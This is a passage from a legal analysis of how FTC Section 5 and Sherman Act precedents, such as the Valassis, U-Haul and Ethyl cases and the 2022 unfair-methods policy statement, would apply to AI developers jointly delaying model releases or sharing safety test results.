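Most earlier cases had involved private conversations, but the FTC refused to accept as a defense that Valassis had spoken in public. If companies could lawfully make such offers in public, it reasoned, they would have no need to make them in secret. An offer on an earnings call may even be more believable than a private one, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. The FTC also acknowledged that companies have good reasons to discuss strategy openly, and that enforcement must not "unduly chill legitimate speech". But the detail of what Valassis said counted against it. The company had never given analysts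 this kind of information before, and they didn't need it. The expiry date of four particular bids was useful mainly to News America.

The FTC's proposed consent order barred Valassis from inviting a competitor in the coupon business to fix prices, divide markets or allocate customers, and from entering any such agreement. It let the company make any disclosure that securities law requires, and it was to last 20 years.

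### U-Haul

The FTC's next case of this kind involved a much vaguer public statement. U-Haul and its closest competitor, Budget, together handled 70% of one-way truck rentals in the United States. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of U-Haul International, Inc., and AMERCO* (2010), quotes memos that U-Haul's chairman, Edward Shoen, sent to regional managers in late 2006. He told them to raise their rates to a fair level or drop below Budget's, and wrote, "EITHER WAY, LET THEM KNOW." Dealers received a script for talking to their counterparts. The manager in Tampa called Budget, and a year later he told U-Haul's senior executives that he had encouraged three Budget locations to raise their rates and that they had done so.

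Shoen made the message public on an earnings call in February 2008, aware that Budget would monitor it. He said U-Haul was trying to show "price leadership" and complained that Budget kept undercutting it. He had asked his managers to "hold the line at a little higher" for a while. He said he would tolerate a gap of 3 to 5% between the two companies' prices but would respond if U-Haul began to lose market share. He was less precise than Schultz. Much of this came in answers to analysts, and he never set out the terms of a deal.

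The FTC nevertheless treated the call itself as an attempt to collude. It wrote in *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2010) that it need not define a market, show market power, establish substantial harm or even find that a company had stated its terms precisely. It also defined an invitation to collude as an improper message to a competitor that a company is "ready and willing to coordinate on price or output". A promise to withhold a model concerns output, so the definition covers release restraints as written.

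The FTC's order was wider too, forbidding U-Haul to tell anyone outside the company, "publicly or privately", that it was willing to raise prices if a competitor did. It also forbade offers to refrain from competing for business if a competitor would do the same. U-Haul could still quote rates to customers and make the disclosures that securities law requires.

### What the settlements are worth

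Both cases ended in consent orders. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and no court has decided whether Section 5 covers an invitation that a rival did not accept. A company facing such a charge has little reason to go to trial, which would take years and expose its internal memos, when the order bars only conduct it could hardly defend. Even a long line of settlements is therefore weaker evidence of what Section 5 covers than the same number of judgments would be.

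FTC commissioners have agreed across party lines that Section 5 covers invitations to collude. *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch* (2010) calls them the "quintessential" conduct for a Section 5 charge. The three commissioners came from both parties, and the final vote in the U-Haul case was 5–0. The Chamber of Commerce, which wants a narrower Section 5, lists four more invitation cases between 2012 and 2016 without objecting to them. The FTC's 2022 policy statement also includes invitations among its examples. If a court did review an FTC order against an invitation to collude, the incipiency argument would be about as strong as it ever gets, because the rival's acceptance would have completed a crime.

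Leibowitz and colleagues also favored relying on Section 5 alone because it might limit the private suits for triple damages that often follow an FTC case. But customers may still be able to sue under state law. In *Liu v. Amerco* (2012), a federal appeals court allowed a U-Haul customer's claim to proceed under a Massachusetts consumer statute that directs courts to follow interpretations of the FTC Act. The court accepted the theory that even a failed attempt to collude could have raised prices. Many other states have statutes modeled on the FTC Act, though the details vary, so an AI developer facing a standalone Section 5 charge cannot safely assume that the FTC will be its only opponent.

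### The public invitation compared with the two cases

In the public invitation, a chief executive writes in a blog post that the company will delay its next model by 90 days if two named rivals do the same. This offer is plainer than Schultz's or Shoen's because it states a condition, names the companies that must meet it and specifies what each would do. If an AI developer were under an order like U-Haul's, covering AI models instead of trucks, the post would probably breach it, since the company offers to hold back from competing on condition that others do too.

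The number of companies matters somewhat. When the FTC refused to let Valassis rely on having spoken publicly, it stressed that the market was a lasting duopoly, where collusion would probably work. An offer to collude is harder to carry out among three developers, especially if Chinese or smaller American developers can take their customers. By 2010, though, the agency no longer thought it had to prove anything about the market.

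A more serious difference is that Valassis and U-Haul both wanted higher prices. The nearest precedent for a restraint on supply is probably *Stone Container* (1998). Stone Container made linerboard, the heavy paper in cardboard boxes. It planned to idle its own mills and buy its competitors' surplus, and it told them so privately and advertised its plans publicly. The FTC alleged that the company was inviting the industry to support a price increase. The aim was therefore still to raise prices, although the method was a production cut, and the case settled like the others.

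The developer's best argument is that the proposed delay may have been legal. The Chamber of Commerce describes an invitation to collude as an offer to enter an agreement that would itself be illegal. When the proposed agreement is price fixing, judges presume the harm and don't need to examine the agreement. But accepting the public invitation would have produced something like the signed agreement, whose legality is in real doubt. If a court would have upheld a 90-day joint delay as reasonable, the executive who proposed it was not attempting anything unlawful.

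This would change what the FTC has to prove in an invitation case. Leibowitz and colleagues said that the FTC need not prove an anticompetitive effect, which is reasonable when the proposal is to raise truck rental rates. To challenge the public invitation, the agency would have to argue about the likely effects of a delay that never took place. It might persuade a judge that any agreement among leading rivals to withhold products deserves the same quick condemnation as price fixing. If it failed, its simplest type of standalone claim would become one of its most complicated.

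The stated safety reason also affects how a court would see the post itself. The FTC said that Valassis gave out information that had no use except to its rival. A blog post about a dangerous capability has many proper readers, including customers, employees, lawmakers and people who might be harmed, and they all benefit from learning that a company thinks its next model needs 90 more days of work. It is less clear what they gain from the condition "we will wait if these two companies wait." It does tell them that the company considers a delay pointless unless others join, but the executive could say that as a description of the market, without offering the two companies terms to accept.

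A safety motive also doesn't settle the question of intent. The complaint against U-Haul dropped the allegation that the statements lacked a legitimate business purpose and relied on a specific intent to facilitate collusion and achieve market power. In the public invitation, the executive obviously intends the rivals to accept, and only the purpose of the resulting coordination is in dispute.

A company that decides on its own to delay, and explains why, has made no offer to its rivals, though they learn the same facts and may follow. Anthropic described its November measures as unilateral. Leaving out the condition that rivals also delay matters legally, not just for tone. The drawback, which the July signatories complained of, is that the company must wait whether or not anyone joins it.

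### When a plea to government becomes an offer to rivals

An executive accused of inviting collusion would probably reply that the post was addressed to the government, and the law strongly protects such appeals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads hoping to ruin their competitors in long-distance trucking had hired a publicity firm to turn voters and officials against the industry. The firm planted material through groups that looked independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek legislation together, even for anticompetitive reasons. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying executive-branch officials. The combined rule is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Because it rests partly on the constitutional right to petition the government, the FTC cannot avoid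 it by charging a Section 5 violation instead.

Three AI developers may therefore meet, draft a bill that would force every company to hold back models above a threshold for 90 days, and lobby for it, even if it would hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI rules. As Huamani quotes them, they object to a "shortcut", an agreement among the companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

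The boundary comes from a case that the FTC brought. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in the District of Columbia's criminal courts stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within weeks. The lawyers argued that they had been petitioning the government, and for a cause that many people thought just. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The doctrine protected the railroads in *Noerr* because they had sought a restraint through legislation, but it did not protect the lawyers, who had imposed a restraint themselves to get legislation.

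The same distinction applies fairly directly to AI companies. The doctrine protects developers who jointly ask Congress to require a pause, but not those who jointly pause until Congress passes a law, however sincerely they want one. The public invitation falls outside the doctrine because the delay it proposes would begin as soon as two companies agreed, with no official involved. Adding a call for federal legislation would not protect the company, because the FTC could charge it over the offer alone.

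Some statements come closer to being invitations to collude. An executive may tell a Senate committee that the company would gladly wait 90 days if the law made everyone wait. Rivals may well hear that offer, but only the government can satisfy its condition. A request for an antitrust waiver is similar. Amodei's essay was petitioning the government to the extent that it asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Godoy reported that the FTC chairman told an audience that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulations and antitrust exemptions. He may oppose a waiver on those grounds, but he could not treat the request as a violation. Asking for a waiver does not protect conversations that took place before one was granted.

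An industry standard can violate antitrust law even if its makers expect governments to adopt it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit, a rival product. Many governments adopted the association's code as law almost automatically, so the steel companies claimed antitrust immunity under *Noerr*. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests. If AI developers agreed on a release threshold in an industry forum and began to observe it, they could not defend themselves by saying that they expected Congress to copy it.

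A developer could also raise a broader free speech defense. The First Amendment does not protect a proposal for an illegal transaction, so this defense, like the rest of the invitation case, depends on whether the proposed delay would have been illegal.

### The four producers in Ethyl

In the parallel delay, the three developers postpone their releases after the same flaw becomes public, without any of them making an offer to the others. The FTC's difficulty with such conduct dates back to its case about lead additives, which were once used in gasoline to prevent engine knock.

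Only four companies had ever made lead antiknock compounds for sale in the United States. Du Pont was the largest in 1974, with 38.4% of sales. Ethyl followed with 33.5%, while PPG (16.2%) and Nalco (11.8%) were much smaller. Judge Mansfield (1984), in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.*, usually called *Ethyl*, described a market in which price cuts made little sense. The compounds were essentially the same whoever made them, and refiners needed them and bought about the same amount whatever the price. Pollution rules had cut sales from over a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980, so no newcomer was likely to build a plant.

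The FTC challenged three facilitating practices, meaning conduct short of agreement that makes it easier for rivals to coordinate:

- **Delivered prices.** All four companies quoted a price that included transport, which made their prices simple to compare.
- **Most-favored-customer clauses.** Du Pont and Ethyl promised buyers that no other customer would pay less. A discount to one refiner would have had to go to all of them, so discounts became expensive.
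- **Advance notice.** Contracts called for 30 days' notice of price increases, and Du Pont and Ethyl gave a few days more. The extra time let a rival announce a matching increase before the first one took effect.

The agency did not claim that the producers had agreed to any of this. The producers' main defense was that without an agreement, only predatory or monopolistic conduct could violate Section 5, but the FTC (1983) rejected it. The commissioners relied on the market's structure, its uniform prices and high profits, and the lack of any offsetting benefit to competition. They ordered Du Pont and Ethyl to change their contracts.

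The Second Circuit set the order aside. Ethyl had adopted the practices before 1948, when it was the only producer and had nobody to coordinate with, and the later entrants had ordinary commercial reasons for copying them. Customers had asked for delivered prices, and advance notice helped them plan their purchases. Competition was also stronger than the FTC had claimed, since Nalco sold more than 80% of its output at a discount. Above all, the judges could not see how a company could comply. The FTC had allowed 30 days' notice but condemned a few days more, and it had found the same practices unfair for some producers but not for others.

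The court then held that where companies in a concentrated market have not agreed, even tacitly, the FTC must show at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or "the absence of an independent legitimate business reason" for the conduct. To win a new case, the FTC would also need substantial evidence that the practices had significantly lessened competition, which the court did not find in this one.

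Judge Lumbard agreed with the result because the evidence was weak, but he did not join the rest of the opinion. He thought Section 5 might be well suited to facilitating practices, since it leads to orders about future conduct and not to prison or triple damages. The standard therefore had two votes, and it binds only the Second Circuit. It still helps large AI developers anywhere in the country, since they have customers in New York and could seek review there.

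### The parallel delay under Ethyl

A serious published flaw is about as good an independent reason for delay as a company could have. In the parallel delay, each board had advice from its own staff that the flaw needed work. The developers that postponed later also knew that a rival was already waiting, which made their own decision easier. *Ethyl* allows for that. Du Pont and Ethyl each set prices knowing that the other would probably respond in kind, and the court treated this as normal in a market with four sellers.

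The reason for a delay, however, has to last as long as the delay does. Suppose a developer's engineers repair the flaw in three weeks, but the board holds the model back for two more months because the company's strongest competitor isn't ready either. The flaw doesn't explain those two months. An internal message that there is no hurry while the others are stuck would give the FTC a basis for a claim under *Ethyl*. The FTC would still struggle to say what the company should have done, because a duty to release every product as soon as it is ready would be hard to defend, especially for products that may be dangerous.

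Section 1 plaintiffs suing over the same facts would need to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than parallel conduct. Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than coincidence or imitation. A classic example is conduct that would hurt each company unless its rivals did the same.

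The developers' own words could be used against them. According to Huamani, the *Buist* complaint cites their senior employees' July statement about competitive pressure as an early stage of the alleged coordination. A lawyer could ask why three companies slowed down in the same month if competition keeps any of them from slowing down alone. The developers could point to the published flaw, because a company that released a model with a notorious defect would lose customers whatever its rivals did. The question would be much harder to answer if the three delays had followed only general concern about AI.

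The AI market also differs from the market for lead additives in that demand is growing and the products are differentiated, so a company that releases while its rivals wait can win a great deal of new business. Silent coordination should therefore be hard to sustain, which helps the developers against the FTC by weakening the sort of structural argument it made in *Ethyl*. The same difficulty hurts them against private plaintiffs, because a jury may suspect that three companies talked if they delay together for no visible reason.

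### The shared testing scheme

*Ethyl* fits the shared testing scheme less well because that scheme begins with an agreement. The developers have agreed to run common tests and share the results with each other, though not to delay anything. Courts examine such exchanges under Section 1 even when nobody has promised to act on the information.

The leading case is *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern states would each tell a competitor, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge that price, but the Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange had kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court added that exchanges can also make markets more competitive, so judges must consider the structure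 of the industry and the nature of the information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), where oil companies shared data on employees' pay with a consultant's help, the Second Circuit was most concerned about specific data on current or future pay that the companies kept from the public.

Reports on unreleased models look problematic on each of these points because they concern future products, come from identifiable companies and are never seen by customers. Sending them through an evaluator doesn't change that if the evaluator passes everything on. With only three participants, removing the companies' names would do little to hide whose results they are, since each developer knows its own and has only two rivals to guess between.

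In the scheme's favor, the reports contain no prices, and the exchange has a safety purpose that the box makers could not claim. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing can catch dangerous behavior that one developer's own tests would miss. Felstead lists joint testing separately from an agreed pause in development, and the law would also treat them separately. The safety purpose justifies sharing what other developers need to find or fix a danger, but it does not obviously justify telling them how close a competitor is to release.

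The two are hard to separate in practice. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks also shows how well it writes and understands code, which is one of the main things customers pay for. The evaluator could reduce the problem by describing the danger and how to detect it, but withholding the score until the model is on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 after those models had been released to the public, so the results revealed nothing about release timing. The Frontier Model Forum's members also have an information-sharing arrangement, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how much it reveals about unreleased models.

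The FTC could bring a standalone Section 5 claim if it could not prove the harm that Section 1 requires. It would cite Justice Black's suggestion in *Cement Institute* that Section 5 has a stricter standard, and *Brown Shoe*, where it did not have to prove the effects of an actual agreement. The developers would cite *Ethyl* and argue that safety was a legitimate reason for the delays. The outcome would probably depend on how the developers used the reports. The FTC would have a weak case if the reports went to safety teams and release dates changed only to fix problems. It would have a much stronger one if a product manager read that a rival had failed a test and then postponed their own launch.

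### Facts that would change the answer

Small changes to the parallel delay would change the analysis a great deal, though advance notice of release dates would probably change it least. Companies that build on an AI model want to know when the next version will arrive, and a developer that publishes a firm date helps them plan, much as the additive producers did. Tentative dates are riskier. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines over the system they used to publish fares, alleging that an airline would announce a fare increase weeks ahead, watch how the others responded and revise the announcement until everyone matched. The airlines settled. If developers posted provisional release dates and kept moving them until all three coincided, they would invite the same charge, and a court could infer an agreement from the sequence of announcements alone.

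Private exchanges of product roadmaps are considerably worse. The advance notice in *Ethyl* survived because it helped customers, but no customer benefits from a schedule that only competitors see. The exchange would itself be an agreement covered by Section 1, and if delays followed, a plaintiff would have a strong plus factor. A developer that thinks others need warning that a dangerous capability is months away can tell the public, a government body or an evaluator that keeps the warning confidential, without sending competitors its launch schedule.

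A common threshold is harder to classify. Suppose three developers each have a published policy of holding back any model that scores above a certain level on a cyberattack test, and all three use the same level. If each took the figure from a government institute or an academic paper, their delays may coincide without any agreement, and under *Boise Cascade* the FTC would have to prove an actual effect on competition. If the companies negotiated the figure among themselves, they would have agreed on only a number, but their existing policies would turn that number into a shared rule for when to wait. A court could easily treat the policies and the negotiated number together as a joint delay. The developers would do better to agree on how to run the test and let each company choose its own cutoff.

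Contact between the companies before the delay is stronger evidence of an agreement than the other changes are. A telephone call between two chief executives, followed a few days later by two postponements, does not prove a conspiracy, because rivals may talk for lawful reasons. Much depends on what they said. If one engineer sends another technical details of the flaw, the message supports the view that each company delayed to repair it. If an executive says that the company is thinking of waiting until the fall and asks about the rival's plans, a jury could infer an agreement from the delays that followed. Even if the rival made no promise and released on time, the question could still count as an invitation to collude.

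A public invitation can serve as the contact between competitors. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a chain of Texas movie theaters wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on competing theaters that showed their films later. Each letter named all eight as recipients. There was no proof that the distributors discussed the demand with one another, but they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors who knowingly join such a plan can form a conspiracy even if they never met to agree on it. If a chief executive publicly offers to wait and the two rivals named in the offer then postpone their models without comment, the offer and the delays may together amount to an agreement that Section 1 forbids. The rivals' best protection would be a record, made at the time, of reasons that would have justified the delay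 without the offer.

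## The test of unfairness in the 2022 policy statement

The invitation settlements and *Ethyl* each concern particular conduct, but the FTC published a general test of unfairness on November 10, 2022, in a 16-page policy statement on the scope of unfair methods of competition. The test requires much less evidence of harm than the appeals courts demanded in the 1980s. The statement guides the agency but does not bind courts.

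The commissioners had voted on the subject twice before 2022. On August 13, 2015, they adopted a one-page statement in a 4–1 vote that crossed party lines, with Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioners Julie Brill, Joshua Wright and Terrell McSweeny in favor and Maureen Ohlhausen against (FTC, 2015). On July 1, 2021, soon after Lina Khan became chair, they withdrew that statement in a 3–2 party-line vote, with Khan, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter in favor and Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson against. The majority called the 2015 policy shortsighted and said it had deepened the agency's "longstanding failure" to pursue unfair methods of competition (FTC, 2021). The 2022 statement passed 3–1, also along party lines, with Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in favor and Wilson against.

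### The two criteria

The FTC starts with the statute's wording and defines a "method of competition" as something a company does, rather than a feature of its market, such as high concentration. A method is unfair if it goes beyond "competition on the merits". The agency's examples of competition on the merits include better products, business skill, truthful advertising, productive research and better terms for workers. When it announced the policy, the FTC summarized unfair methods as tactics that companies use to gain an advantage without competing on the merits, and that tend to reduce competition.

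That summary doesn't quite fit a joint delay, because developers who all wait 90 days gain no advantage over one another. The arrangement appeals to them because none of them falls behind. The FTC would answer that they still gain in a way that harms their customers, because each avoids the cost of keeping up with the others.

To decide whether conduct goes beyond competition on the merits, the FTC applies two criteria:

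1. The nature of the conduct. It may be coercive, exploitative, collusive, abusive, deceptive or predatory, or use economic power in some similar way. Depending on the circumstances, it may also be "otherwise restrictive or exclusionary".
2. Its tendency. The conduct must tend to harm competitive conditions, for example by shutting companies out, weakening competition between rivals, limiting choice or otherwise hurting consumers.

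Under this test, conduct "may" have one of the listed qualities but "must" have the harmful tendency, so a company could violate Section 5 without doing anything coercive, collusive or deceptive. "Restrictive" is the loosest term in the list. Any company that withholds a finished model restricts what its customers can buy, and if that were enough, the first criterion would exclude almost nothing. The FTC presumably means something narrower, since it makes the term depend on circumstances, but it doesn't say which circumstances count.

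The most important word for release restraints is "collusive", which the FTC also leaves undefined. Developers who publish their agreement and explain the danger behind it would object that collusion means a secret plan to profit at customers' expense. Collusion clearly does not have to be secret, because the FTC charged Valassis over a call that anyone could hear. It is less clear whether collusion requires a selfish purpose. Antitrust lawyers often use the word for any coordination by which rivals avoid competing, and the signed agreement fits that meaning well.

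### The sliding scale

The FTC weighs the two criteria together, so it asks for less evidence of a harmful tendency when conduct is plainly unfair. When conduct is not unfair on its face, the agency looks more closely at the market and may consider the company's size, power and purpose. For example, it would need almost no evidence about the truck rental business to challenge a company's offer to raise rates together with a competitor. It would need much more evidence to challenge a contract term that many honest companies use.

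The FTC also lists things that it does not have to prove, and three of them bear on AI.

Under the 2022 test, the FTC need not show that the conduct had any actual effect. A tendency to raise prices, reduce output, limit choice, lower quality or slow innovation is enough. *Boise Cascade*, by contrast, required proof of an actual effect on prices. The FTC would therefore not have to determine when three models would have been released if the developers had not coordinated.

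The FTC also does not have to define a market or prove market power if other evidence shows the harmful tendency. This would spare it a difficult argument about which products compete with the three developers' best models. Economists could disagree about that for months, because a customer who wants a coding assistant may accept a Chinese open-weight model, while a bank may refuse to consider one. Plaintiffs in rule-of-reason cases often lose on such questions before a judge considers the purpose of the restraint.

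Finally, when assessing harm, the FTC may consider a company's practice together with the same or similar conduct by others, much as Justice Douglas did in *Motion Picture Advertising*. In the parallel delay, customers could use two other suppliers if only one company postponed its release, but they would have to wait if all three did.

Once the FTC makes its case on these terms, the company can offer a justification, but the agency accepts only some kinds and puts the burden of proof on the company.

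### The listed examples

The statement ends with a long list of conduct that the FTC or the courts have treated as unfair. Some of the conduct violates the Sherman or Clayton Act. The FTC describes other examples as early stages of such violations, or as contrary to the spirit of those laws. It says the list is not exhaustive.

The 2022 policy statement lists invitations to collude among early-stage violations. It therefore covers a public invitation to delay AI releases if the proposed delay would have been unlawful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is otherwise hostile to the statement, calls invitations to collude perhaps the clearest and most widely accepted example of a standalone Section 5 violation.

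Another entry on the list covers practices that facilitate tacit coordination, which the FTC alleged unsuccessfully in *Ethyl*. It most closely matches the shared testing scheme, whose reports would help each developer guess when the others will release. The entry shows that the FTC still believes in the theory, but a court would want to know what has changed since the agency lost *Ethyl* in 1984.

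The FTC also lists joint ventures that tend to "ripen" into antitrust violations. An evaluator that three developers set up and fund together might qualify, particularly if its work grew from running tests into recommending release dates. The Chamber objects that the FTC cites only *Yamaha Motor v. FTC* (1981) for this example. That case concerned a joint venture in outboard motors, which the court condemned under the Clayton Act without needing a broader reading of Section 5.

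Another entry covers deception in standard setting, and it could apply if one developer misled its rivals into delaying a release. Suppose a developer in the shared testing scheme exaggerates a danger in its own model, hoping that the other two will stop to check theirs, and then releases on time. The word "deceptive" would fit this conduct, and the developer could hardly defend it on safety grounds.

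The entry on parallel exclusionary conduct is probably not relevant to the parallel delay, despite the similar name. It concerns several companies that each shut competitors out and together close the market. Three developers who postpone their models leave the market open to anyone with a model to sell.

### How the 2015 test differed

The 2015 statement set out three principles for standalone claims. It described Section 5 as reaching conduct that offends the spirit of the antitrust laws, or that could violate them "if allowed to mature or complete". The two statements agree on this scope but differ on what the FTC has to show and when it should use the power.

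The first principle was consumer welfare, which antitrust lawyers usually measure by the prices, quality and choice that buyers get. In 2022 the FTC stopped using consumer welfare as its guide and said that harm to workers or other market participants could also count. This change probably matters less for AI releases than for most conduct, because the people waiting for a delayed model would mainly be its customers, and harm to customers counts under both tests.

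The second principle matters much more. In 2015, the commissioners promised to use "a framework similar to the rule of reason", under which conduct had to cause harm to competition or be likely to cause it, and to consider efficiencies and business justifications. The 2022 statement replaces likely harm with a tendency to harm. An act can have a harmful tendency even if it will probably cause no harm in the particular case. For example, an offer to two rivals can tend to harm competition even if they are almost certain to refuse it.

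Under the third principle, the FTC was "less likely" to bring a standalone claim where the Sherman or Clayton Act was enough to address the harm. The 2022 statement contains no such preference. The older rule would have steered the FTC toward Sherman Act charges, which private plaintiffs can repeat in their own suits, so it was less favorable to developers than it might appear.

Critics of the 2015 statement disagreed about how much it limited the FTC. Khan, in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, called it a "full retreat" that made Section 5 nearly identical in reach to the Sherman Act. Ohlhausen had voted against it because she thought it had almost no limits. In her dissent, which the FTC published with the statement, she applied it to the facts of *Official Airline Guides*. She read the three principles as allowing the FTC to bring the same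 case it lost in 1980, because listing commuter flights would have helped travelers and increased competition among airlines, and the ordinary antitrust laws offered no remedy. She thought the conduct in *Ethyl* and *Boise Cascade* was "arguably fair game" too.

Ohlhausen was closer to the text. The 2015 statement was written to guide claims beyond the Sherman Act and did not abolish them. Within a year of adopting it, the FTC brought three more cases over invitations to collude. The Chamber lists all three in a footnote, yet it also writes that the agency brought no standalone cases "relying on" the statement. Both can be true if the FTC was continuing an established type of case and didn't need the new framework. If so, nobody learned how the framework would apply to unfamiliar conduct, such as a safety pause.

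### Wilson's dissent and the Chamber's critique

Wilson had objected to the change of policy before the new test existed. In July 2021 the majority issued a further statement explaining why it had withdrawn the 2015 policy. Phillips and Wilson (2021), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*, complained that the majority had spent seven pages arguing that precedents did not bind it and "not a word" on what limits it recognized.

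In her November 2022 dissent, Commissioner Christine Wilson wrote that once the FTC labels conduct "facially unfair", the new test's second criterion, whether the conduct tends to negatively affect competitive conditions, becomes "essentially irrelevant". If the agency does reach that criterion, she argued, it can satisfy it by asserting such a tendency, which need not come from the accused company's own conduct. She concluded that this left the meaning of unfairness to the political preferences of whoever held office.

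Wilson slightly overstated her first point, because the FTC says that conduct must always tend to harm competition. But the FTC sets no minimum for the evidence of that tendency. If a company's conduct looks bad enough, the commissioners could infer the tendency from the description of the conduct alone, so her account of how the test would work in practice is hard to fault.

The Chamber's paper of April 2026 quotes her analysis at length and also argues that the 2022 statement repeats the defects that led the FTC to lose its cases in the 1980s, including unclear criteria. The Chamber also complains that the statement opens with a dozen Supreme Court decisions, all but one of them at least 50 years old. The exception, *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, rested on a Sherman Act violation.

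The complaint about old cases is weak by itself, since a Supreme Court decision does not expire. The complaint about unclear criteria is much stronger. A lawyer whose client wants to join a testing scheme can estimate whether the scheme is likely to delay anyone's release, but would have far more difficulty advising whether three commissioners will find it "restrictive".

Khan, joined by Slaughter and Bedoya, answered that Congress had chosen a flexible phrase over a fixed list and left an expert agency to work out its meaning. She added that courts had developed the rule of reason for the Sherman Act, and that no precedent required the FTC to apply it in full to standalone Section 5 claims. For limits, she pointed to the definitions of "method of competition", "unfair" and the harmful tendency, which the agency had drawn from about 180 judicial opinions.

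Khan was right about the history, but people still need some idea of what a flexible standard prohibits, and part of her own evidence supports this. She quoted a 1913 Senate committee report, which complained that the outcomes of Sherman Act cases had become "impossible to predict". Legislators who disliked the rule of reason because it was unpredictable would not obviously have preferred a sliding scale between undefined terms.

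Her account of the FTC's defeats in the 1980s is also too generous to the agency. She wrote that none of the three decisions narrowed Section 5 and that the agency had merely failed to prove its facts in each case. That is a fair description of *Boise Cascade*, but the FTC lost *Official Airline Guides* on the law, and *Ethyl* requires a sign of oppressiveness that the 2022 test leaves out.

The Chamber would replace broad statements with guidance on one practice at a time. After taking public comments, the FTC would state which conduct it meant to challenge, in what market conditions, and why. The Chamber considers invitations to collude, deception of standard-setting bodies, and non-compete clauses ready for such guidance. It does not mention AI safety agreements, but the method would suit them. Developers could learn more from a short document on which test results rivals may exchange,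 and when, than from another general definition of unfairness.

### The four test situations under both statements

The results below are inferences from the wording of the two statements. The FTC has never applied either one to an AI release. The 2022 column leaves out safety as a justification because the agency would consider it only after establishing its case. The 2015 column includes it because the commissioners then treated business justifications as part of the test.

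| Test situation | First criterion: nature of the conduct | Second criterion: harmful tendency | Likely result in 2022 terms | Likely result in 2015 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Clear. Rivals promise one another not to release, so "collusive" fits. | Clear. Customers wait up to 90 days for better models. | Unfair, unless the FTC accepts a justification | Open. The FTC would probably charge a Sherman Act violation and weigh harm against benefits. |
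| Public invitation | Fairly clear, if the proposed delay would itself be collusive | Present in the offer, though nobody accepted | Unfair, unless the FTC accepts a justification | Probably unfair, but the developer could dispute that harm was likely |
| Parallel delay | Weak. Only "restrictive" fits. | Possible, if the FTC adds the three delays together | Probably not unfair | Almost certainly not unfair |
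| Shared testing scheme | Mixed. The reports may facilitate tacit coordination. | Probable, if they reveal how close a rival is to release | Uncertain, even if no release date has moved | Probably not unfair, unless delays are likely to follow |

For the signed agreement, the 2015 and 2022 tests differ mainly in how much the FTC would have to measure. Because the existing models stay on sale, customers lose only the improvement the new ones would have brought. Under the 2015 test, an economist would have to estimate how much that improvement was worth and whether the new models would have been ready on time without the agreement. The agreement looks unfair on its face under the 2022 test, so the FTC could largely skip the estimate.

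Under the 2015 wording, the case of the public invitation depends on when the FTC measures the harm, a question Ohlhausen raised that year. A month after the post, neither rival had replied and the model was on sale, so there was plainly no harm. On the day of the post, both rivals could still have accepted. But if they were always unlikely to accept, the developer could argue that its offer was never "likely" to harm competition. The FTC might well lose that argument under the 2015 wording, although it settled three invitation cases while that wording was in force. The 2022 wording avoids the problem because an offer to restrain competition tends toward harm even if rivals are unlikely to accept it.

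The result for the parallel delay is much the same under either statement, which may surprise readers of Wilson's dissent. The FTC could add the three postponements together to show that customers had to wait, but that would satisfy only the second criterion. For the first, it would have to look at the companies' purpose, and each board has a record of its own staff's advice about a serious flaw. The FTC's definition of a method of competition is another obstacle. The three companies can't help noticing one another's decisions largely because the market has so few sellers, and the FTC says that concentration alone is not a method of competition.

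The choice of test matters most for the shared testing scheme. If, after a year, engineers had used the reports to fix two dangerous behaviors and no company had changed a release date, an FTC that followed the 2015 statement would see a real benefit and no likely harm, and would probably close the investigation. An FTC that followed the 2022 statement could argue that developers who know their rivals' results tend to compete less hard, without having to show that any release was late. Withholding the scores until a model is on sale would remove most of that tendency.

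### Its force in December 2026

The Chamber found it remarkable that the 2022 statement was still in effect in April 2026, more than a year after control of the FTC changed. The agency has discarded other policies from that period. In September 2026 it rescinded one that required health apps to warn users when their medical data had been breached, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. There was no public report by early December that it had rescinded the statement on unfair methods of competition, so that statement is probably still in force. One reason may be that not everyone at the agency wants a narrower Section 5. Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* describes a sitting commissioner's "ambitious vision" for that authority.

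Developers should not rely heavily on the statement, whether it appears to permit or forbid their conduct. A majority of the commissioners can withdraw it at any meeting, and in 2021 the commission withdrew the previous one with almost no notice. A company that followed the statement would have a sympathetic argument but no legal immunity. In court, the FTC would have to prove that a company violated Section 5, not just the statement. The statement argues that Congress meant judges to defer to the agency, but *Loper Bright* has since weakened that argument.

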